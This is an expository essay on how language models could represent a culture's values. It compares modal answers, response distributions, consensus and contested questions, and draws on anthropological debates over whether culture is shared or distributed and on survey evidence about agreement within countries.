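# What it means for a language model to represent a culture's values

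## What is being asked when a model is told to represent a culture's values?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write. People in many countries use the same few models, and ask about marriage, money and raising children as well as code. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether these models represent the values of different cultures. But members of a culture disagree with each other, so an instruction to represent its values does not fully specify what the model should output. If 55% of a country's adults approve of something and 45% disapprove, the model could give the majority's answer, give each answer as often as people do, or report that the country is split.

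### Values, norms and cultures

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) defines values as beliefs tied to feeling that refer to desirable goals and serve as standards for judging. In his account, values apply across situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions or objects. For example, caring for one's parents is a value, while the expectation that the eldest son takes them into his house is a norm. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes norms as a group's rules, maintained by social pressure, about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden.

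A person can follow a norm without caring about the value behind it. *Norms in the Wild*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, describes her explanation that people prefer to follow certain rules provided they expect others to behave in certain ways and to hold certain views about how one ought to behave. Those expectations can be wrong, so it helps to distinguish a *personal value*, what a person says he or she considers important or right, from a *perceived norm*, what that person believes others in the community value or expect.

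Culture is harder to define. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as information, including beliefs, preferences, norms and skills, that passes between people through behaviour rather than genes. According to *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), research on language technology most often defines culture as the artefacts and practices that a social group shares. Only the second definition requires culture to be shared, and anthropologists have long argued over that requirement. As a working definition, a culture is the set of beliefs, values and norms that members of a community learn from one another, however unevenly they hold them.

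In practice, researchers usually treat a country as a stand-in for a culture, because survey data are reported by country. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 standard tests of what language models know or reproduce about cultures. The recurring faults it lists include treating countries as cultures and overlooking the diversity within them.

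Most of the country data come from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed national samples in almost 120 societies since 1981 about religion, family, work, politics, gender equality and immigration, among other topics. Its seventh wave, which ran mainly from 2017 to 2022, has 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Most interviews were face to face. The survey required an effective sample of 1,200 adults in countries of more than two million people, and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. Samples of this size are enough to estimate a national percentage to within a few points, but estimates for small minorities are less reliable. The fieldwork can further limit who is represented. For example, GESIS lists Hindi as the only interview language in India.

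### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If a researcher gives it a survey question with options labelled A to D, they can read off the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to add up to 100%, which makes them look like survey percentages.

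Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, measured this resemblance by comparing the probability a model gave each answer to a survey question with the share of a country's respondents who chose that answer. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model, one of Anthropic's at the time, gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

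But a survey percentage gives the share of people who chose an answer, while a model's probability describes how the program will behave. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that a model that spreads its probability widely may reflect real disagreement or may be uncertain.

To turn probabilities into the words a user reads, the program also has to pick tokens, and a setting called temperature governs how. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule: the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results. If a model gives 55% to yes and 45% to no, at a temperature of 1 it says yes in about 55 of 100 fresh conversations. At 0.5 it says yes in about 60, and as the temperature approaches zero it says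 yes every time. A user who asks once gets one answer, but over many conversations the same probabilities can yield either the majority's answer or the population's spread of answers, depending on a setting that most users never see.

*Country prompting* means telling a model to answer as people from a named country, or to predict their answers. The wording matters more than one might expect. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models with three different cues:

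- "I am from Kenya", which tells the model about the user.
- "Answer as if you are from Kenya", which assigns it a role.
- "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?", which asks for a prediction.

They then measured how far each cue moved the model's answer towards the actual spread of answers in that country, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. GPT-5.4 started about 0.34 away. The first cue brought it closer by 0.007, the second by 0.031 and the third by 0.073. The three cues had almost the same effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each bringing it closer by 0.018 or 0.019. The comparison is harder to interpret because every prompt ended by asking for the option closest to "your view", even though the request was for somebody else's.

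Other studies word the instruction differently. Abels and colleagues, for example, ask the model to answer as a typical individual from the country. A typical Kenyan presumably holds the common view, whereas "someone from Kenya" could be any Kenyan.

### Three senses of "represent"

The request is unclear partly because "represent" has two meanings, which Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes with the example of a trial. A lawyer represents a client before the court by acting for the client. The same lawyer may also represent the client to the jury as an innocent bystander, which means portraying the client in a certain way. Acting for someone relates two parties, but portraying them also involves a description, which can be wrong.

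For language models, it is useful to split portrayal again, because a model can portray people by describing them or by imitating them. "Represent" then has three senses, and each fits a different request.

**Describing what people value.** Suppose a student asks a model how people in Kenya feel about adult children paying for their parents' care. The model should answer with a claim about Kenyans that survey data could confirm or refute. It can include percentages or mention that views differ between cities and the countryside.

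Sometimes a user wants the model to answer as people from a culture would. For example, a survey designer might ask it to fill in a questionnaire the way a Kenyan respondent would, in order to find the confusing items before fieldwork. The model's output should resemble a Kenyan's answers, because even an accurate paragraph about the range of Kenyan opinion would be useless for this purpose.

A model may be asked to **speak on people's behalf**. For example, an official might write, "We are changing the rules on elder care. Give us the Kenyan community's position and we will record it as theirs." The model's output then counts as the community's own statement.

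Only the first two senses reduce to accuracy. Political theory is more useful for the third, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* organises much of that theory around two demands: authorisation, the process by which a representative gains the standing to act for others, and accountability, the means by which those others can demand an explanation or impose a penalty. A model that predicted a community's answers perfectly would still have neither. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a model might be more impartial because it has no class or citizenship and loses nothing when taxes rise. But the same detachment seems like a defect in someone who is meant to speak for a community.

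Researchers have nonetheless begun work on this third sense. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) reports a case study of training language models to stand in for particular people in a group seeking consensus. A person can at least agree to such an arrangement and withdraw from it, but it is much less clear who could do so for a culture.

### Four targets and three kinds of pluralism

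Even when a request is clearly for a description or clearly for an imitation, the model still needs a target, and there are four main candidates.

The **modal answer** is the answer that more members of a group give than any other. The **response distribution** is the share of the group that gives each possible answer. Much of the technical literature defines representation by the response distribution. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's "representativeness" as the match between its distribution of opinions and a population's. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines cultural value alignment as agreement with the distribution of judgments within a community.

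The third candidate is the **consensus key**, the set of culturally correct answers to a set of questions. Cultural consensus theory, a family of statistical models from anthropology, estimates this key from the pattern of agreement among people. The fourth is to **flag contested questions**, those on which members of a culture disagree enough that one answer would misdescribe them. For these questions, the language model's answer describes where the culture is divided.

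These targets overlap with a better-known scheme. "Alignment" is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, asked what it could mean when humans differ. They distinguished three aims:

- *Overton pluralism* is the aim that one response sets out the range of reasonable views on a question.
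- *Steerable pluralism* is the aim that a model faithfully follows a stated perspective when asked to.
- *Distributional pluralism* is the aim that a model's answers occur with the same frequencies as a population's answers.

Distributional pluralism targets the response distribution. Overton pluralism comes close to flagging contested questions, but a response can list every reasonable view without showing how many people hold each, or which people. Steerable pluralism, which includes country prompting, does not specify which of the four targets to use. Sorensen and colleagues note that even when a model conditions on a population, people within that population may disagree.

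Wu and Bodhwani add that each aim is incomplete until someone specifies whose answers count: a whole population, a country compared with other countries, or a subgroup. They sorted 29 works by aim and reference group, with some works in more than one category. For countries or regions, ten works pursued distributional pluralism and seven pursued steerable pluralism. None pursued Overton pluralism at that level, although it is the aim closest to telling users where a country is divided.

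### Four example questions

An invented example shows how much the targets can differ. In it, we learn about a country by asking four yes-or-no questions of 1,000 adults, 500 in a northern district and 500 in a southern one.

| | Yes in the north | Yes in the south | Yes overall | What people expect of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 92% | 92% | 92% | – |
| Q2 | 55% | 55% | 55% | – |
| Q3 | 90% | 20% | 55% | – |
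| Q4 | 55% (in private) | 55% (in private) | 55% | 80% expect most others to say no |

The modal answer to all four questions is yes. Finding it requires knowing only which answer is most common, so a model that aims for it treats near-unanimity and a narrow majority alike. Answering yes misdescribes 80 people on Q1 and 450 on each of the other questions. On Q3, 400 of those 450 people live in the south.

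To represent the response distribution, a model needs the actual percentages. With them it can tell Q1 from the rest, but Q2, Q3 and Q4 still look identical, at 55 to 45. To separate Q2 from Q3 it needs the percentages for each district, and a good overall score does not show that it has them. Wu and Bodhwani make this point with two hypothetical groups, and the same reasoning applies here. If a model has the districts of Q3 backwards and predicts 20% yes in the north and 90% in the south, its overall prediction of 55% is correct, but it is off by 70 percentage points in each district.

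Nobody can compute a consensus key from this table, because cultural consensus theory works from who agrees with whom across many questions and so needs each person's full set of answers. Totals for one question, or for four, don't show how each person answered.

A model that flags contested questions needs the percentages, a breakdown of how opinion varies by district, and a threshold for calling a question contested. The threshold is a matter of judgment, because few people would call Q1 contested and most would call Q2 contested, but no statistic determines where to draw the line between them. The breakdown matters because opinion is split differently on Q2 and Q3. People disagree within each district on Q2, while the split on Q3 appears only in the national figures. A northerner who asks about the north should be told that nine in ten people there say yes to Q3, which is nearly the level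 of agreement on Q1.

Q4 needs a different kind of data. Its private answers match those of Q2 in every column, so no breakdown by district can distinguish them. The difference appears only if researchers also ask people what they think others would say. In Q4, 800 adults expect a majority for no but only 450 say no themselves, so at least 350 of the 550 who say yes must believe that most people disagree with them. A user who asks what people in this country think should hear that a small majority says yes, but one who asks what the neighbours will expect needs the opposite answer.

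## Is a culture what its members share, or how their differences are organised?

On the *shared view*, a culture consists of the beliefs and values its members have in common. On the *distributed view*, it consists of beliefs and values spread unevenly among people, including how their differences fit together. If a country's adults split 55 to 45 on a question, an anthropologist who holds the shared view might conclude that the country's culture contains no answer to it. One who holds the distributed view would count the split as part of the culture and think a correct description has to include who is on each side.

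On the shared view, a language model would therefore need a list of answers to represent a culture, whereas on the distributed view it would need something closer to a map of who believes what.

### The shared view

In *Primitive Culture* (1871), the English anthropologist Edward Tylor gave a much-quoted definition of culture as a complex whole that includes knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom and other "capabilities and habits acquired by man as a member of society". Read strictly, this definition counts any habit a person learns by living among others, whether or not everyone learns the same ones. But Tylor worked as though everyone did. Early in the book he argued that societies are regular enough for a student to ignore individual differences and generalise about the opinions of whole nations, much as someone looking down on an army from a hill sees regiments and not soldiers.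 For Tylor, a correct description of a culture was an inventory of a people's customs and beliefs.

Ruth Benedict, an American anthropologist, thought that an inventory missed how the items fit together. In *Patterns of Culture* (1934) she described a culture as "a more or less consistent pattern of thought and action". She portrayed the Zuñi of New Mexico as prizing moderation, the Kwakiutl of the Northwest Coast as competing fiercely for prestige, and the people of Dobu, an island off New Guinea, as suspicious even of their spouses. On her account, a description is correct if it finds the pattern that makes separate customs intelligible together. She did not think that every culture has such a pattern or that every member fits it. She wrote at some length about people whose temperament their society had no use for, but she still explained them in terms of the pattern, as people it did not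 suit.

Her book belonged to the culture and personality movement. Kelly, Chao and colleagues write in *Culture and Personality* that the movement was at the core of anthropology in the first half of the twentieth century. It had no official doctrine, but most of its members agreed that adult behaviour is "culturally patterned".

In a 1957 essay, Ward Goodenough wrote that a society's culture is whatever a person has to know or believe in order to act in ways its members accept. *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism* (Appell, 1973) calls this a narrow sense of culture because it leaves out a society's objects and behaviour. But it suggests a clear test of an anthropologist's description, which is to give the written rules to a stranger and see whether members accept how he behaves. If they keep correcting him, the description is wrong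 or incomplete. The stranger can pass without caring about the rules, for example by taking off his shoes at the door even if he thinks the custom is silly.

The best argument for the shared view is that people could not live together without common understandings. Aunger (1999), who attacks the shared view in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, calls this its main justification. He cites the anthropologist Robert Borofsky's version, that people must share some understanding to communicate or take part in the same tasks. This is hard to deny, since drivers who disagree about which side of the road to use will crash, and listeners can't follow an instruction if they attach other meanings to its words.

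Some social scientists have claimed a good deal more. Wallace (1961), in *Culture and Personality*, collected examples in order to attack them:

- David Aberle and four co-authors listed a "shared, articulated set of goals" among the conditions that any human society must meet.
- The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm held that most members of a culture need a common core of character, so that they want to act as they have to act.
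- Margaret Mead suggested that in a mixed culture such as the contemporary United States, almost anyone may find the existing forms of expression inadequate and be driven into psychosomatic ones.

Borofsky's claim differs greatly from these. Two people need some common words to strike a bargain, but that does not mean they need common goals.

### The distributed view

James Owen Dorsey's *Omaha sociology* (1884) is a report on the Omaha of Nebraska. Miller (1985), in *Excursions in Siouan Sociology*, recounts how Dorsey checked the manuscript with Two Crows, an Omaha man who visited Washington in 1882. Most of the information in it had come from Francis La Flesche and Dorsey's own fieldwork. When Two Crows contradicted a claim, Dorsey printed it with the note "Two Crows denies it", without deciding who was right.

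Edward Sapir, a linguist and anthropologist, wrote in 1938 that such remarks had once shocked him, because an ethnographer was supposed to settle the facts before publishing. By 1938 he thought Dorsey had been ahead of his time. Two Crows was as good an authority on Omaha custom as the people he contradicted, so an outsider had no obvious reason to call their version the culture and his a mistake.

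Sapir (1932) had already explained why such conflicts are to be expected. *Cultural Anthropology and Psychiatry* placed the "true locus of culture" in the interactions of specific individuals and in the meanings each person takes from them. Sapir imagined two neighbours, both called John Doe and enrolled in the same municipal ward. One pays taxes on a house there and knows several officials, and the ward is as real to him as rain or sunshine. The other does not know that the town has wards. The municipal office classifies them identically, but Sapir thought that on this small scale their cultures differed as much as Italian culture does from Turkish. He called the anthropologist's usual concept of culture "something of a statistical fiction". On his account, a correct description traces a pattern to particular people and reports what it means to them.

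Sapir (1934) observed in *The Emergence of the Concept of Personality in a Study of Cultures* that we tend to explain the behaviour of people we know by their personalities and the behaviour of strangers by their culture. An outsider may therefore see more uniformity in a culture than its members do.

John Roberts argued that memory limits how much of a culture its members can share. In 1964 he proposed treating a culture as an economy of information, which people create, store, pass on, use and lose. Even a small society has more information than one person can remember. As Aunger summarises the point, nobody can therefore be fully competent in every social task, so people specialise and no ethnographer can rely on one informant. One villager may know how to set a broken bone and another the funeral songs, so an accurate description of the culture has to record who holds the knowledge as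 well as what it contains.

The anthropologist Theodore Schwartz (not the psychologist Shalom Schwartz) turned this into a general model. Each person has a private stock of beliefs, values and ways of interpreting events, and a culture is all of these stocks together, including their overlaps and contradictions. What everybody shares is part of the culture but does not define it. On this model, a correct description of a culture gives the distribution of what its members hold, including which beliefs go together and in whom. Saucier, in *The Utility of Distributive Models of Culture for Personality Science*, names Schwartz's 1978 essay as one of three works in which distributive models took their full form. The other two are Wallace's 1961 book and a 1971 work by Goodenough, so Goodenough cannot be described simply as someone who defines culture by what its members share.

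In 1975, Pertti and Gretel Pelto argued that fieldworkers had mostly assumed uniformity within a culture without measuring it. Researchers who did check had found that members of the same society disagreed about the names of plants and colours, and even about what to call relatives. The Peltos saw this variation as part of a culture. They thought a correct description should report the range of answers and try to explain it, which an ethnographer cannot do by interviewing only a few well-informed elders.

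Dan Sperber asked why some beliefs become common. He called his approach an epidemiology of representations. One person's belief leads to something public, such as a remark or a ritual, from which other people form their own, often altered, versions of the belief. Most ideas die out. Aunger reports Sperber's hypothesis that the ideas that last are easy to communicate and change little as people pass them on. For Sperber, describing a culture correctly means recording how its beliefs are distributed and identifying the mechanisms that distributed them.

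Aunger places Sperber on both sides of the dispute, as a theorist of culture as consensus and as a model for the alternative. The two roles can be compatible, because a theory of why some ideas become common can still treat rare ideas as cultural, just as an epidemiologist can study why some diseases become common and still count rare ones as diseases.

### Coordination without common motives

Wallace gave the most influential answer to the argument that people need common understandings in order to cooperate. He ridiculed the belief that a society falls apart unless its members are "threaded like beads on a string of common motives". He called the view behind this belief the *replication of uniformity*, in which each generation acquires the same motives and beliefs as the one before, and society works because its members are alike. In his own view, the *organization of diversity*, people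 with different motives and beliefs coordinate their behaviour.

An invented example shows how this could work. In a certain town, families give a memorial meal forty days after a death. A widow orders a sheep from the butcher because she believes the meal helps her dead husband. The butcher thinks that death is the end and wants the money. Their exchange depends on two expectations:

- The widow expects that if she orders the meat, it will be ready on the day.
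- The butcher expects that if he has it ready, she will pay.

These are different beliefs about different people, but they match because each person correctly predicts what the other will do next. Neither needs to know the other's reasons. Even if the butcher believed that the widow only wanted to impress her relatives, she would still get her sheep.

Wallace thought that such arrangements have advantages over uniformity because they spare people the work of learning one another's motives and allow a society to become more complicated than any of its members can understand. For example, the widow can get her meat without anyone in the town understanding its whole economy.

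But the widow and the butcher still speak the same language, use the same money and count the forty days in the same way. Wallace's argument therefore refutes the claim that cooperation needs common goals, but not Borofsky's more modest claim that it needs some common understanding.

Aunger tries to go further, drawing on Wallace and Marc Swartz to argue that interaction requires only a general ability to play roles. People use this ability to build up complementary expectations as they deal with each other. This might explain how two traders without a common language start trading, but by the time their expectations have settled, they have established a convention that both know. Shared knowledge therefore seems to be a result of coordination as well as a condition for it.

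The example also shows that a questionnaire could miss a custom people share. When asked whether the meal helps the dead, the widow says yes and the butcher says no, so a list of the townspeople's shared beliefs would leave that belief out. Yet both take part in the custom, and both would be surprised if a family skipped it.

### Aunger's case against defining culture by sharing

Wallace criticised one reason for thinking that people must share a culture, while Aunger criticises the definition of culture as something shared. Aunger also used data on food avoidances in the Ituri Forest of central Africa to test a statistical method for finding shared beliefs, but his conceptual arguments do not depend on that test.

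His main opponents are the cognitive anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and A. Kimball Romney. The theory of shared cultural knowledge is among the work for which Romney is best known, according to a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024). *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presented the formal version, cultural consensus theory. It assumes that each question put to informants has a correct answer.

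Every belief starts in one person's head. If sharing makes a belief cultural, it must become cultural at some point as it spreads, and Aunger asks whether that point is 51%, 75% or 90% of the population. Claudia Strauss and Naomi Quinn had already replied that the choice is "simply a matter of taste". Aunger thinks that a definition by sharing implies a change in the nature of the belief, and he wants to know what the change is. Strauss and Quinn's reply would be a good one if "cultural" worked like "tall", since nothing special happens to a person who reaches 180 centimetres.

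D'Andrade argued that knowledge is cultural when others in the group sanction people for lacking it or using it wrongly. The start of such sanctions is a real change, and identifying it requires no percentage. But sanctioned beliefs can differ from popular ones. On Q4 of the four example questions, 55% of adults privately say yes, while 80% expect most others to say no. If neighbours penalise people for saying yes, the cultural answer is "no" by D'Andrade's criterion and "yes" by a head count. The threshold argument therefore works against definitions based on frequency, and D'Andrade's definition avoids it only because it isn't based on frequency.

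Anthropologists define culture as shared, but when they study actual groups they find considerable disagreement about most items. D'Andrade called this a "minor scandal at the heart of the study of culture". Aunger concludes that where people differ this much, an average or most common answer may represent only a few of them.

The problem gets worse with more questions. Suppose that within each district, a person's answers to the four example questions are independent of one another. Then the share of northerners who give the modal answer, yes, to all four is 0.92 × 0.55 × 0.90 × 0.55, or about 25%. In the south, where only 20% say yes to Q3, it is under 6%. Overall, about 153 of the 1,000 adults give all four modal answers, so a description of the typical citizen based on those answers would fit fewer than one person in six.

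Wallace had encountered the same difficulty in his fieldwork. In 1952 he reported that only 37% of 70 Tuscarora adults given inkblot tests in New York State fell within the most common personality type.

Romney replies that much of the variation is error. Aunger quotes a 1996 paper on kinship terms in which Romney and his co-authors argued that a group's pooled answers are a better guide to what is in a person's mind than that person's own responses, because pooling is much more reliable. Treating disagreement as error makes sense only when a question has a correct answer, so the argument is plausible for kinship terms. Someone who misreads a question can put "uncle" in the wrong place and would accept the correction. The argument is much less plausible for values. If a woman says that daughters should inherit as much as sons, and most of her neighbours disagree, their pooled answer is not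 a better estimate of her opinion than her own answer.

Aunger thinks the history of a culture depends on how well beliefs spread, not on whether they count as norms, because a belief that nobody passes on dies with its owner. He adds that a perfectly uniform culture could not change from within, because it would contain no alternatives for people to adopt. Anyone who describes only the consensus therefore needs an outside cause to explain why it shifts.

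D'Andrade argued that widespread beliefs gain emotional force once other people enforce them. Aunger concedes in a footnote that if this is right, becoming a norm may make a belief spread faster. This concession is important because it makes sharing one of the causes in his own account of cultural change. Someone who defines a culture as what its members share could also say that describing a culture and explaining its changes are separate tasks, just as a grammar of modern English need not explain how English lost most of its case endings. That seems fair, but readers can't tell from a description that leaves out the minority positions where it is likely to go out of date.

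**People overestimate agreement.** People tend to overestimate how widely others share their opinions, which is called the *false-consensus effect*. Aunger cites it against the idea that sharing matters because people behave differently depending on how many others agree with them. He thinks people know the views of like-minded friends and assume that strangers hold them too. Social order can then survive a lot of real disagreement because people don't notice it. However, the same finding suggests that beliefs about what is shared help to hold a society together even when they are false. A full description of the culture would have to include these beliefs, which a count of personal values would leave out.

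**The system may exist only in the ethnography.** Aunger, following Pascal Boyer, argues that ethnographers fill the gaps between their informants' statements until they have a coherent system, and then treat it as what people literally think. Defenders answer that individuals reflect the system only imperfectly. This defence works well for grammar because, although no English speaker can state all the rules, a linguist can test a proposed rule by asking speakers whether a sentence sounds right. It is harder to see how anyone would test a worldview that an ethnographer assembled from a handful of interviews.

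Some of Aunger's best evidence comes from cases where people learn something from each other but disagree about it, or agree without having learned it from each other. People in many places classify foods as "hot" or "cold", in a sense that derives from Hippocrates's theory of bodily humours. They almost certainly learned the scheme from each other, because so many people are very unlikely to have invented it separately. Yet Aunger reports that case studies consistently find too little agreement to meet the usual standard for consensus. James Boster and Susan Weller found that Americans, who have no such tradition, agreed about which foods are hot or cold as much as members of a group that does.

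If so, a belief can be cultural without being widely shared, and people can agree without a cultural system behind their agreement. The second claim is weaker, because Boster and Weller suggested that the Americans were applying what they all knew about spicy food and serving temperatures, which is also shared cultural knowledge, though about a different subject.

Aunger proposes calling a belief cultural if its holder learned it from others. This is close to Tylor's wording of 1871 but does not assume uniformity. Under this definition, a rumour that one person has told to one friend counts as culture, and someone who asks what Kenyans value does not want to hear about every such rumour. Aunger accepts that a useful description therefore needs to include how common each belief is, even if the definition of culture does not. He recommends representing a group by a distribution of values rather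 than a single value. He allows single values when no better data exist or when the topic is a norm, provided the researcher makes clear how widely people share them.

### Culture as public meaning

Theorists of sharing and of distribution mostly place culture in people's minds and disagree about how widely it is shared. Clifford Geertz rejected the idea that culture is in the mind. "Culture is public because meaning is", he wrote in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973), and he singled out Goodenough as a leading proponent of the opposite view.

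Geertz borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement in both. The second boy's movement is a wink because it counts as a signal in a public code, and a third boy can use the same code to make fun of the wink. To understand the scene, an observer has to know what the movement means there, which can't be learned from the percentage of boys who wink.

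Survey answers raise the same problem. Suppose two people both say family is very important in their lives. One means she would accept her father's choice of husband, and the other means he would support his sister if she refused their father's choice. Whether we count their answers or average them, the two appear to agree.

Conversely, people can share meanings while they disagree in their opinions. Two cousins who quarrel over whether a wedding gift was insultingly small agree about what an insultingly small gift would imply about the giver, or they would have nothing to quarrel about. Whether the members of a culture agree therefore depends on whether we are asking about their opinions or about the meanings behind them.

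For Geertz, a correct description explains what people's actions mean to them well enough for an outsider to follow what is going on. He called this *thick description*. Its weakness is that interpreters who read the same event differently have no settled procedure for deciding who is right. Aunger complains that symbolic anthropologists put great effort into representations of culture that exist only in their own minds.

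Power is another difficulty. Aunger quotes Roger Keesing's warning that shared values may sustain some people's interests and work against those of others. An account of what a custom means may therefore describe only what it means to the people who benefit from it. Lila Abu-Lughod took this worry further and argued against the concept of culture itself.

If Geertz is right, a language model could reproduce every percentage in the World Values Survey and still misstate people's reasons. Checking the model against any of the numerical targets (the modal answer, the response distribution or the consensus key) would not reveal the mistake.

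### Where the views make different predictions

The shared and distributed views imply different patterns of disagreement. If a group has one set of answers that people know imperfectly, their differences from it should be scattered. Knowledgeable people should differ from it less often, and so agree with each other more than novices do. If beliefs are distributed by role and experience, the differences should cluster, with the same people differing together on the same questions. Experts might then agree with each other but disagree with the majority.

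Answers to Q3 cluster by district. Q2 is unclear, because its split might follow age or occupation, which the table does not record. Asking the same people again a month later would also help distinguish convictions from slips, which are less likely to recur.

The two views can also be tested on cooperation. If a society needs shared goals, as Aberle and his co-authors argued, cooperation should suffer as people's goals diverge. Wallace's argument implies that people can keep cooperating as long as they still predict each other correctly. In the town with the memorial meals, the custom could survive a slow loss of belief in the afterlife, because families may keep ordering the meals for other reasons. But a rumour that families had stopped paying their butchers could end it within weeks, because butchers would no longer expect to be paid.

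In other respects the views are compatible, because a culture contains some things that nearly everyone knows and others that few people do. Sapir gave an example of each from the Northwest Coast. The Haida were divided into two groups, the Eagles and the Ravens, and had to marry outside their own group. Any normal Haida could have told a visitor this. But the account of five stacked worlds in Bella Coola religion came from a single informant, and Sapir could not tell whether it was a common belief, one person's fantasy or one person's elaboration of something simpler.

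D'Andrade eventually took a similar position. Aunger notes that by 1995 D'Andrade distinguished between domains that people share because they need to communicate and pool their expertise, and less widely shared knowledge that marks off subgroups. He believed anthropologists had to understand both the distributed and the "high consensus" aspects of culture, and no longer thought the issue was how shared it is.

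Speakers can share a language while differing in organised ways. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Intra-Cultural Variability*, Wilk (1995) recalled Goodenough's comparison of cultures with ways of speaking. Every speaker has a distinct personal version of a language, every group develops a dialect, and dialects can be sorted into larger families in more than one way. A surgeon and a sailor each use words the other has never heard, but they share enough grammar to explain them. Expertise often depends on shared knowledge of who has which skills. Villagers who can't set a broken bone may all be able to name the woman who can.

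Values do not fit neatly with either grammar, which members of a culture share, or surgery, which they leave to specialists. People need common words to hold a conversation, but neighbours can live side by side with different ideas about inheritance or religion. People also do not consult those with unusual values the way they consult surgeons. Theory alone therefore cannot settle which of the two values resemble more, and the answer may differ from one value to the next.

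## How much do people in one country agree about values?

Surveys find that, on most values, people within a country differ from each other much more than country averages do. This favours the distributed view, although the result depends on what the survey asks and how one interprets the statistics.

### Dividing the variance

Variance measures how spread out a set of answers is, by averaging the squared distance between each answer and the mean. When the answers come from several countries, the variance splits into two parts. The part *between* countries reflects how far each country's mean is from the overall mean, and the part *within* countries reflects how far people's answers are from their own country's mean.

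If we treat the two districts in Q3 of the four example questions as countries, and count yes as 1 and no as 0, the north's average is 0.90, the south's is 0.20, and the overall average is 0.55. Both countries are 0.35 away from the overall average, so the variance between them is 0.35², or 0.1225. The variance is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 within the north and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 within the south, an average of 0.125. The total variance is 0.2475, of which 49% is between the countries and about half is within them, even though their averages differ by 70 percentage points.

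The same arithmetic for other pairs of equally large countries gives:

| Yes in country A | Yes in country B | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 0% |
| 57% | 43% | 2% |
| 67% | 33% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% | 49% |

Two countries can have opposite majority answers even when the share is only 12%, as when two-thirds of one say yes and two-thirds of the other say no. The share also does not measure agreement within a country, since it is zero whenever the same percentage of people in both countries say yes, whether that is 92% or 55%.

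Careless answers and misread questions add to the variance within countries, which makes country look less important than it is. But correcting for this noise makes only a modest difference unless the noise is very large. If a fifth of all the variance were noise, the correction would raise country's share of the variance from 12% to 15%.

### Abstract values: agreement that crosses borders

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets that measure values in different ways:

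- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries.

A study summarised by Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. According to their summary, a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the variance between individuals. The study's conclusion was that this consensus refutes strong claims that culture determines values.

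People agree most about values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence, which people nearly everywhere rate as important. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found a similar ranking of values in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, samples of teachers from 56 and samples of college students from 54. Benevolence (care for the people close to you), self-direction and universalism ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the common ranking.

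So people in one country do agree a good deal about values, but mostly about values they share with the rest of humanity. Kenyans, for example, probably put kindness to their families above power, but Norwegians probably do too. This is a problem for the shared view, which requires values that members of a culture hold in common and outsiders do not. Fischer and Schwartz found only one good candidate, *conformity* values, which include obedience and self-discipline.

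People can agree on an abstract value and still associate different things with it. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to list situations in which particular values mattered and describe what people did in them. The typical behaviours differed between the countries in several cases, although answers also varied a lot within each country. In a second study, 677 participants could usually match behaviours to the right value, even behaviours that only people from another country had mentioned. The countries therefore seem to differ more in which examples come to mind than in what the words mean, at least among fairly well-off students.

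But the choice of example can matter. Hanel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. Anyone who inferred their views on gender equality from their answers about equality in general would have been wrong.

### Country compared with occupation and wealth

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework. Hofstede's surveys of IBM staff around 1970 made values the usual measure of culture in management research. His four original dimensions are power distance (acceptance of unequal power), individualism, masculinity (the priority of competition and success over care and solidarity) and uncertainty avoidance. Across 32 countries and regions, 16–21% of the variance in values lay between countries and 79–84% within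 them. Something other than country may therefore explain more of the variance.

These figures are not directly comparable with those of Fischer and Schwartz because each data point in the analysis was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes many of the differences between individuals, which is probably part of the reason country explains more here. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's data in which country explained only 1–7% of the variance in individual answers.

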